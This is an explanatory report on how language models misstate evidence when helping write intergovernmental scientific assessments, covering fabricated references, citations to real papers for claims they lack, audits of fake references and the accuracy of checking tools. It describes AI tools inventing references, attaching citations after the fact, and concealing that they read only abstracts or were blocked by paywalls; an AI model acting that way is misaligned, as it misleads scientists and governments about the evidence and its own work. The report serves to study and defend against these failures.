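# Honesty failures when language models synthesize evidence for intergovernmental scientific assessments

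## How scientific assessments are made, and where language models enter

An assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts judge the state of knowledge on a subject. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988 that now has 195 member governments. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on nature, and guideline panels of the World Health Organization (WHO) do it for medicine and public health. The main task is evidence synthesis, which means finding, appraising and combining existing studies to answer a question.

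Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now do part of this work. They search for papers, sort them, pull out results and draft prose much faster than people can. They can also misstate the evidence in ways that are hard to spot. A draft may cite a paper that does not exist, or cite a real paper for a result it does not contain. It may also present an unresolved dispute as settled. Governments rely on the finished reports, so it matters how often these errors occur and how many the experts catch.

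### The path of one finding

In 2021 the IPCC concluded, in the physical-science volume of its sixth assessment, that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat through the Atlantic, will very likely weaken over this century. It had only medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. "Very likely" and "medium confidence" are examples of calibrated language, the fixed terms used in assessments to express how certain a finding is.

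The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) describes how an IPCC assessment report is written. A steering committee wrote the document to brief a workshop in Reading, England, and the IPCC has not endorsed it. Experts meet to sketch an outline, which governments then agree in plenary. Governments and observer organizations nominate five or six authors for every place, and the elected leaders of each Working Group choose 10 to 20 lead authors per chapter. The three Working Groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The lead authors find and read the literature, and they recruit contributing authors to give technical help.

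Assessment authors largely decide for themselves how to search the literature. To synthesize empirical evidence, climate researchers still mostly write traditional literature reviews, which typically have no explicit protocol for which studies to look for or exclude. The studies used to support a sentence about the AMOC therefore depend a good deal on what its authors already know.

Lead authors meet four times, for a week each time. The first meeting leads to a rough draft for internal use. After the second, a first-order draft goes out to expert reviewers. The third leads to a second-order draft, which experts and governments review along with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that governments approve line by line. The fourth leads to the final drafts. Throughout, the authors use their judgment rather than a formula to decide how good the evidence is, how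 far the studies agree, and what confidence level to give each finding.

Reviewers volunteer, subject to screening. Authors must respond to every comment, either accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it, and the IPCC publishes all the comments and responses once governments have accepted the report. Each chapter has two or three Review Editors, who make sure that authors consider the comments properly. According to a factsheet from the IPCC (2024), they also ensure that the text reflects genuine differences of view in the literature. Chapter scientists, who assist the authors, check the references. Their role developed through practice and is not mentioned in the IPCC's procedures.

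At the end, government delegations negotiate the wording of the Summary for Policymakers line by line, almost always by consensus. They accept or reject the long underlying report as a whole. If the negotiation changes a sentence in the summary, authors may adjust the chapters to match, which insiders call "trickle-back". The whole process can take three to four years.

IPBES follows much the same process but draws on a wider range of evidence. Each of its assessments has a liaison group for Indigenous and local knowledge and holds dialogue workshops from scoping to review. For the 2019 Global Assessment, an online call for material brought in 1,199 extra documents. IPBES also accepts songs, art and videos as evidence.

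WHO panels typically ask narrower questions, such as whether a drug lowers mortality in a defined group of patients. A separate team answers each question with a systematic review that follows a protocol fixed in advance. The panel then rates the certainty of the evidence using the GRADE framework, which considers risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias, and issues a recommendation. Governments do not negotiate the text. A model's errors are much easier to measure here than in an IPCC chapter, because written inclusion criteria provide a standard to measure against.

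### The workload

The sixth assessment cited about 60,000 references, with 14,000 each for Working Groups I and III and 32,000 for Working Group II. An IPCC infographic lists 234 volunteer authors, 1,891 individual expert reviewers and 47 reviewing governments for Working Group I, which covers the physical science. The first-order draft received 23,462 comments, the second-order draft 51,387 and the final government round 3,158. The total of 78,007 is about 333 comments per author, and the group's 14,000 references are about 60 per author. About 63% of these authors were new to the process.

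Citations understate how much authors read. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the volume's reference list notes that authors may assess many papers they never cite. Citations also don't show how much of the literature went unread. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (2025), by Al Khourdajie, a researcher at Imperial College London, reports that the first assessment cited a number of studies equal to 60% of the indexed climate literature, and the sixth only about 15%. Al Khourdajie allows that authors may simply have become more selective. But the literature doubles roughly every five to six years, and a single year now brings about as many new climate studies as the first four assessments covered combined.

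Language narrows the evidence base further. Carbon Brief estimated that only 11 references in the Working Group I list were in a language other than English. In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), 20% of responses indicated that a chapter had assessed any non-English work, and suggestions for widening the range of papers included AI.

The IPCC has appointed 664 authors and Review Editors for its seventh assessment, and they face pressure to use these tools. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

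### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that developers have fitted to an enormous body of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the function again, perhaps thousands of times. The probability of a whole text is the product of p(token | all earlier tokens) over all its tokens. Developers train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. This makes the output more useful and accurate, but the model still produces text one token at a time.

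Without a search tool, a language model doesn't look up references. It generates the surname, year and journal as it generates any other text, by producing a probable sequence of words. The result is usually right for a famous paper, because the reference recurs throughout the training text, but for an obscure paper it may be a plausible mix of different references.

Users can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, so that the same question tends to get the same answer. This improves only consistency. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a misreading of the science is then repeated every time.

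Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model draw on a collection of papers when it answers a question. Software splits the papers into chunks and indexes them. When someone asks a question, the software finds the chunks that match it best, by shared words or similar meaning, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then cite passages that a person can open and check. The search may still miss the relevant chunk, or the model may misread a chunk it was given.

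A research agent runs a language model in a loop to search, read, run code, write and revise with little human input. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes one for climate science. A researcher types a request in plain language and gets back an assessment that combines the published literature with new calculations on climate data. The literature concerns CMIP6, a coordinated set of climate-model experiments, and includes more than 7,000 open-access papers.

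Errors compound over many steps, according to the IPCC's background paper. For example, if each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only about 60% of the time. An agent that reviews its own output can correct some of these errors.

### The tasks people give to models

Search is the most familiar task. Authors have traditionally searched databases by keyword, which misses papers that use other terms. Tools such as Elicit and SciSpace search by meaning instead, as Al Khourdajie describes.

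For screening, experts typically label a sample of papers as relevant or not, and a program trained on those labels classifies the rest. Many of these classifiers, including some that use ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate text, only sort documents. They can wrongly exclude a relevant study, but they cannot invent a reference because they generate no text.

Data extraction comes next. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026), a model receives the full text of each paper that passed screening and records the paper's focus, the systems studied, the methods and the outcomes in a fixed format. Software then pools these entries across papers. Using a model is appealing because people extract data slowly and do not always agree, but the risk is that errors in the model's entries cannot be seen after pooling.

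Drafting a synthesis is harder for language models than finding papers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools against a published, human-written review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Three tools each wrote a synthesis organized around ten questions. The tools could help a researcher find and read papers but did not synthesize them effectively, so such a synthesis is best treated as a list of claims to verify. The test covered only one topic in meteorology, and a published review is smaller than an assessment chapter.

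The last task is answering questions about the finished report. The IPCC's sixth assessment runs to about 8,000 pages, so people ask about it using chatbots such as ChatClimate and ClimateQA, which draw partly on IPCC reports. The IPCC is meant to give governments one agreed account, but chatbots can vary their answers. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues give the example of two policymakers who both ask for a summary of projected permafrost melt and receive subtly different replies.

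### What assessment authors do now

There is little evidence on how assessment authors actually use language models. The survey of Working Group I authors ran in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues list work that could help the IPCC decide what to do, including studies of how authors feel about AI and use it in their own research. Better data may come from the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, the first product of the seventh cycle, because each of its chapter teams must declare its AI use. The report's guidance note includes a seven-page table of uses for which tools are available or already common among scientists. The table suggests a wide range of uses but doesn't include how often each occurs.

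Press coverage of AI in climate science mostly concerns uses other than drafting assessments. Tandon (2026) questioned ten specialists for Carbon Brief in *Experts: How are climate scientists using artificial intelligence?* The answers begin with weather and climate forecasting, where models trained on past weather data now compete with the best conventional systems. These models produce forecasts, which reach an assessment through the papers its authors cite. Wide use of AI in climate science is therefore weak evidence about whether a person or a language model drafted a chapter. Tandon does list overreliance on unverified results among the risks for the field.

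The closest look at drafting comes from outside the IPCC. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 13 climate scientists spent five weeks writing an IPCC-like assessment with Google's Gemini model, on the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Many of the scientists had experience leading such reports. Gemini proposed an outline, which the scientists rewrote, and then drafted sections from a collection of about 1,660 papers. The model's draft had 26 references, which rose to 79 as the scientists edited it and fell to 67 in the final text. Most of the model's content survived in some form, but the scientists contributed 58.3% of the finished report.

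The group logged 46 and a half hours on a job that its members estimated would normally take 100 to 200, which implies a speed-up of roughly two to four times. Yet 38% of them put the speed-up at seven times or more in a survey afterwards, so the estimates are hard to reconcile and should be treated with some caution. The scientists also co-wrote the paper with Google DeepMind staff. They saw some familiar faults: trouble combining quantitative results, missing caveats, muddled reference numbers, and a tendency to give way when a user pushed back. Everyone in the group wrote, and no separate team reviewed the draft, so the experiment cannot show what external review would have caught.

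### What counts as an honesty failure

An honesty failure is model output that misleads a reader about the evidence or the work done on it, whether or not anything like intent is involved.

Some people will object to calling these failures dishonest. On a narrow view, dishonesty means asserting what one believes to be false. A model that generates a nonexistent reference, with no internal sign that the reference is false, has then made a mistake, and calling it dishonest treats a program as a liar. This view is useful in practice because it separates problems that need different repairs. Better retrieval helps a system that lacks a piece of information, but may do nothing for one that has the information and outputs something else.

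On a wider view of dishonesty, asserting something implies having grounds for it, so an unsupported assertion misleads whatever the speaker believes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this in people in the essay *On Bullshit*, which is about talk produced with no concern for whether it is true. Frankfurt thought such talk a greater enemy of the truth than lying. Citations support the wider view, because readers take a name and a year after a sentence to mean that somebody consulted the source.

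The definition above is as broad as the wider view and leaves open what, if anything, a model believes. A government delegate sees only the text, and a false reference in it does the same harm whatever produced it. But this definition groups very different things under one name, so it helps to distinguish three of them.

A plain error is a false statement about the evidence, such as reporting a figure of 2.4 as 4.2, and anyone can find it by checking the source. A misleading omission can give readers the wrong picture even if every sentence is true. For example, a draft on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) could cite studies that project gradual weakening but omit those that find a risk of a tipping point. Checking the draft's citations would not reveal the omission.

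Concealment means hiding something about how the work was done. For example, a tool might hit a paywall, read only the abstract and cite the paper as though it had read all of it. This is one reason to follow the advice in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* to search with subscription access and review where and why the tool was blocked.

Which failure to look for depends on the stage of the work:

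| Stage | Failure that arises there |
|---|---|
| Suggesting references | Fabricated reference: the publication does not exist |
| Search and screening | Low recall: the step finds too small a share of all the relevant studies |
| Reading and data extraction | Unsupported citation: the publication is real but does not contain what the draft cites it for |
| Drafting the synthesis | False consensus: the summary reports more agreement than there is |
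| Wording the findings | Too much certainty, or overgeneralization: the result covers more people, places or conditions than the study did |
| Expert and government review | Errors from earlier stages pass unnoticed |
| Answering questions about the finished report | Replies lose the calibrated language or differ between users |

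## References to studies that do not exist

Fabricated references are the easiest honesty failure to prove, because searching the right databases usually shows whether a paper exists. Researchers have now audited well over 100 million references in journal articles, preprints and conference papers. None of the audits described here covers an IPCC, IPBES or WHO report, although fabricated references have turned up in government reports.

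### How a model invents a reference

A fabricated reference can look ordinary. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one that an AI model generated. It credits the researchers Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378.

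A model working without search would build this reference one piece at a time. Schleider is a probable first author because Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Schleider's past collaborators then become probable co-authors. The title reuses words from these authors' real titles. Volume 18 fits the year 2022, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article, begins like the journal's other DOIs. Each piece is a sensible guess given the pieces before it, but nothing in the process checks whether a paper matching all of them exists.

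The model produces genuine references in the same way, so the question is why some come out right and others do not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical answer. They start from what looks like an easier task, which is to sort statements into true and false. A model that reliably generated true statements could also do the sorting, since it would give true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability. If the training text does not contain enough information to sort the statements, the model cannot reliably generate true ones either. For a model that has finished only the first stage of training, on a large body of text, they prove that

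err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. The term err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the model's error rate at sorting a test set that is half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones. The model labels a statement true if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible statements that are false. |V| is the number that are valid. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels true and their total probability in the training distribution. In words, the model's rate of false output is at least twice its sorting error rate, minus two corrections that are often small.

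For example, if someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can't infer it from any pattern. It can do little better than chance at sorting true dates from false ones, so err_iiv is close to 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the lower bound on the error rate is close to 1. Many details of a reference are as arbitrary as birthdays, since you can't infer from a paper's subject that it starts on page 351.

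Models are also more likely to get a fact wrong if it appears only once in their training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much the text has missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, used this idea to derive a lower bound on false output, and gave references to non-existent articles as an example of the problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is why models get references to obscure papers wrong more often than references to famous ones. Obscure regional studies are also the papers that assessment authors are most likely to need help finding.

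Fabrication is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Developers also train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false output. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

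Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a guess raises the score on average only if its chance of being right is above 90%. The argument explains why guessing improves scores under the usual scoring, but experiments are needed to measure how much fabrication a change of scoring would remove.

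### Invented papers and altered ones

Some fabricated references are entirely invented, while others attach false details to a real paper. For *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues searched the computing education literature and confirmed 30 fabricated references by hand. Thirteen matched no real paper, and the other 17 combined a real title with false authors and sometimes a false venue or year. One of these gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

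Altered references are harder to classify. Misspelling one author of a real paper is an ordinary human mistake, but a reference that gives a real title three invented authors describes a publication that does not exist, even though a search for the title will find something. Auditors disagree about which altered references to count as nonexistent, which is one reason their numbers differ.

Fabrication can also happen after a person has chosen the sources. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the aging brain that it had published nine months earlier. According to *谁的锅？*, a Chinese news article (李 and 梅, 2026), the authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs, which identify papers in the main biomedical database, into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references could not be found in public databases.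 An assessment author who reads every paper but has a chatbot format the bibliography runs the same risk.

Checking references doesn't always catch false ones. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references for fabrications. Topaz missed a false reference that the chatbot had added, but a journal editor noticed it, as Topaz told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese newspaper. The episode led Topaz to start the largest audit of biomedical references so far.

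### What search access changes

Earlier tests found that 14% to 95% of the references generated by models without web search were false, depending on the model and how the testers asked. Most people now use models that can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three of these: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each of 931 real papers, they gave the models the title and the first author or authors, and asked for a full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists.

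The models got 83.6% of the details right, left out 10.1% and invented 1.8%. The remaining details were partly right or belonged to a different paper. The errors were spread across many references, so only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail.

Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the cited paper was. It was 92.7% for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. The models ran a search for 97.4% of the references, but Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely on what they learned in training. Search quality matters too, since Gemini scored 83.4% on recent papers and the other two models about 55%.

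The 1.8% and the earlier 14–95% measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that search has nearly solved the problem. The earlier tests mostly asked models to suggest papers, whereas here the models already had the title of a real one. The 1.8% is the rate of invented details, and the test was unlikely to catch a wholly invented paper. The models tested were current in early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

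### How many reach print

Topaz and four colleagues published their audit as a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team examined 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. For each reference with an identifier, their software fetched the record under that identifier and compared it with the printed reference. If the two disagreed and further filters did not explain the mismatch, the software searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted the reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

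A check of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Few papers were affected, but the rate rose steeply, from about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 over the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. In one extreme case, a 2025 article on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references checked were false.

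Review articles had a higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers against 10.6. This matters for assessments because panels rely on reviews to cover literatures too large to read in full. Part of the gap may reflect reviews' longer reference lists, since the team counted per paper rather than per reference. Topaz also suggests that people are especially likely to use AI to summarize many papers.

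Topaz reports that 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted at the time of the audit. Many of the papers were recent, so some corrections may still come. Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want every affected paper retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). But Topaz would retract only those in which the false references are central to the conclusions, and thinks that many of the other cases are honest mistakes.

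The audit has clear limits. The team estimated that 91% of the references it labelled fabricated were fabricated, which implies that roughly 360 of the 4,046 were not. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. The team left out more than a fifth of all references because they lacked a usable identifier. It also could not tell whether a false reference came from a language model, deliberate fraud or a paper mill, a business that sells fake or low-quality manuscripts.

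In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They first matched 95.1% of the references using two large databases. They then removed non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and looked up what remained in Google Scholar.

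Some real papers still have no match after all this, as was the case before ChatGPT existed. The team therefore estimated fabrication from the overall share of unmatched references instead of judging each one. They used the share up to late 2022, which was fairly stable, as a baseline and counted any later rise above it as fabrication. For example, if the share rose from 1.0% to 1.3%, they would estimate that 0.3% of references were fabricated.

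By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law, were fabricated. The steepest growth began in mid-2024. The projected total for 2025 was 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections. Papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models had more fabricated references, which supports the view that models are a major cause. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

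The two audits disagree widely, even about the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Per reference, the gap is roughly twentyfold. Topaz's method misses any fabrication without an identifier and counts only references that fail every check, so its total is probably far too low. Zhao's baseline method could overcount, because it assumes that the unmatched share would have stayed flat without language models. If authors also began to cite more sources that databases don't cover, those would count as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues ran several sensitivity tests and consider their figure a lower bound. Both audits show a sharp rise from 2024, which is much more certain than either total.

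In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not match, and the researchers checked those papers by hand. They confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 papers, 10% of those flagged. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of all papers examined from that year) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%).

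For research in general, Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 contained at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist, 22 were fine and 13 were unclear. Those 65 are about 1.6% of the sample, roughly seven times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for the same year.

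### What this could mean for an assessment

Suppose a future assessment on the scale of the sixth drew on 66,000 papers, and one in 277 contained a fabricated reference, as in biomedicine in early 2026. About 238 real papers (66,000 ÷ 277) would then have a fabricated entry in their reference lists. The assessment would be wrong only if its authors copied a fabricated entry or relied on a claim that rested on one.

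The true number for climate research could be quite different. An assessment cites papers from many years, and most of those written before 2023 predate the problem. The same calculation gives 23 papers at the 2023 rate and more than 1,000 at the 1.6% that Naddaf and Quill's sample suggests. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in social science and computer science than in other fields, so the IPCC volume on cutting emissions, which uses a lot of social science, may be more exposed than the one on physical science. They also found lower rates in papers by larger teams. Assessment authors choose what they cite, which should keep out some of the worst papers.

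### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, a researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the rate at 0.144% (13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked), less than a hundredth of the original estimate.

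The main problem was extracting text from PDFs, which often loses the spaces between words, so a valid DOI ran into whatever came after it. The software then looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded the DOI as invented. It also treated fragments of tables as references. For 16 of the 50 papers, it extracted no references. The second time, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files and checked 326 doubtful cases individually.

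None of the 939 references that the first version of the audit called phantoms was fabricated. Most were real papers, and 208 matched nothing in the authors' reference lists. The first version therefore missed all 13 actual fabrications, nine of which were in papers it had failed to read, while reporting a very high fabrication rate. The new count also has limits, since no second person checked the verdicts and 11 of the 13 cases come from two papers.

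A short formula shows why this can happen to any audit of a rare error. Let p be the true share of fabricated references, s the share of these that the software catches, and f the share of good references that it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When p is about 0.001, false flags outnumber correct ones unless f is also around 0.001 or less. Software that wrongly flags 2% of good references will report about 2% fabrication even when none are fabricated. An audit's headline rate therefore means little until somebody has checked a sample of the flags by hand. Subtracting a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did, also works if f stays constant over time.

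### What checking tools can and cannot do

The same arithmetic applies to an assessment team that wants to screen its own draft. Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The team runs it on 10,000 references, of which 14 are fabricated, close to the rate that İlter found. The checker catches about 13 of the fabricated references but also flags about 200 of the 9,986 good ones, so only about 6% of its flags are right. For half the flags to be right, it would have to flag no more than about 0.13% of good references.

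Such a tool would still be useful because it would reduce the number of references a person has to look up from 10,000 to 213, which a chapter scientist could do in a few days. The danger is that someone might treat a flag as proof and delete a sound reference, or accuse its author, without checking.

Current tools seem to be much less accurate than this imaginary one. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these references, 33 had serious problems, such as a wrong title, a wrong DOI or no trace of the publication, and 71 were good.

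| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The references came from only three documents, so the percentages are rough. But even the tool with the fewest false alarms wrongly flagged 28% of the good references. At that rate, a list of 10,000 would produce nearly 2,800 false alarms. Badalova and Mayr trace the errors to poor extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

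Those gaps would be a particular problem for assessments. Databases of journal articles often lack theses, technical reports and workshop papers, and they cover some non-English journals poorly. They also would not list the songs and videos that IPBES accepts. A tool that flags every missing record as suspicious would cast the most doubt on the evidence these bodies are trying hardest to include. İlter recommends that tools separate "not found" from "not checked" and show the evidence for each result rather than just a pass or fail.

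Database records can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's records. The most common cause, with 229 cases, was a fault in the publisher's data, where the reference printed in the paper was correct.

Altered references cause the opposite problem, because they can pass the checks. In İlter's audit, nine of the 13 fabrications mixed elements of real publications, and an automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine. Two others carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them. Checking against Google Scholar is also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for papers that do not exist, which Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them.

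Publishers already use such tools, with people checking the results. For ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submitted papers and passed 9,000 on for manual checks, according to Naddaf and Quill. The organizers then rejected every submission in which they found a fabricated reference.

It may be easier to stop the model from writing the reference at all. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib that takes an identifier and fetches the official record without using a language model. When they had the models revise their references against these records, the share that were correct in every detail rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Models that searched and revised in a single step introduced errors into 4.8% of what had been correct, compared with 0.8% when revision was a separate, later step. An assessment team could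 go further and copy the official record directly into its reference list. That would prevent what happened in the *PNAS* paper, where the PubMed IDs already pointed to official records. Copying the record would guarantee that each paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it.

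## Real studies cited for what they do not say

Long before ChatGPT, authors cited real papers for claims that the papers do not make. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one case. A research team reviewed 220 papers that used focus groups and counted the groups in each. The average was 8.4, with a range from 1 to 96, and the team did not recommend a number. It later examined 205 articles that referred to its study and found that 50.7% of them misrepresented descriptive information as a recommendation.

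A working link shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the specific claim or is adequate for the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health information, treats these as three separate questions.

### Where the link breaks

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model works from chunks of papers, and a chunk can lose the words that limit its meaning. For example, a paragraph that projects 80 cm of sea-level rise may come from a section whose heading restricts it to very high emissions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran an automated check on passages that two research agents had copied from web pages. The check rated 3.8% of one agent's passages and 6.4% of the other's as missing necessary context.

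A model may also answer from what it learned in training and add a source afterwards, in which case the citation can be correct only by luck. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model already has the answer from training, and it receives one document that gives the answer and another about Berlin's nightlife. If it only looks for a document containing the word "Berlin", it may cite the one about nightlife. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were attempts to justify an answer the model already had.

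van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran it twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which parts of the model affected whether it began a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The part of the computation that held the answer itself was not among the most decisive. Citing can therefore run partly in parallel with answering. The main experiments used questions with one-fact answers, so a larger model writing a long text may work differently.

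Al Khourdajie notes that summary tools such as SciSpace and Elicit often work from abstracts rather than full papers, and abstracts usually give the main result without all of its conditions.

A citation can also copy a number correctly but change or omit what it refers to. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, repeat an example in which authors wrote of "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In climate science, the baseline is a common source of this error. A temperature 1.5°C above the late nineteenth-century average is much lower than one 1.5°C above the 1990s average, but a paper may describe either as "1.5°C of warming".

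Finally, a model may treat a passing mention as a finding. In the test on the Spanish plume weather pattern, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* gave the full text of all 102 articles to the coding agents Codex and Claude Code and to NotebookLM, which answers from uploaded documents. Of these articles, 84 mention the pattern only in passing. Codex classified 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. An author who relied on these labels would greatly overestimate how much evidence existed.

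### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers use two measures to describe how well citations support a text. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations fully support them. (This is different from the recall of a search, which is the share of relevant studies it finds.)

Here is an invented paragraph on sea-level rise, with five invented sources:

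| Sentence | Citation | What the source contains | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Global sea level rose by about 20 cm between 1901 and 2018. | A | The same figure for the same period | Yes |
| 2. The rise has sped up since the 1970s, mainly because ice is melting faster. | B, C | B shows the speed-up and C shows the cause | Yes, together |
| 3. At one island, the sea rose by 12 mm a year. | D | A rise of 12 cm in 20 years, which is 6 mm a year | No |
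| 4. The sea could rise another 50 cm by 2100 and flood two million homes. | E | The 50 cm projection, but nothing about homes | No |
| 5. Coastal marshes can keep pace with a slow rise. | None | – | No |

If a citation counts as supporting when it backs at least part of its sentence, A, B, C and E pass and D fails, so citation precision is 4/5, or 80%. Only the first two sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 2/5, or 40%.

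Precision depends heavily on the counting rules. If each citation had to support its whole sentence alone, only A would pass, and precision would fall to 20%. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing AI research tools, calls precision "citation accuracy" and adds "thoroughness", the number of accurate citations in an answer divided by the number its sources could have supported. In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, but ten accurate ones were possible, so thoroughness is 40%.

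### How often people make the same mistake

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies in which researchers compared claims in medical publications with the sources cited for them, covering about 32,000 quotations. A "quotation" here means any claim an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way. The error was serious in 8.0% of quotations, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all, and minor in 7.8%. Another 5.3% cited a paper that only quoted the original, which many researchers count as an error.

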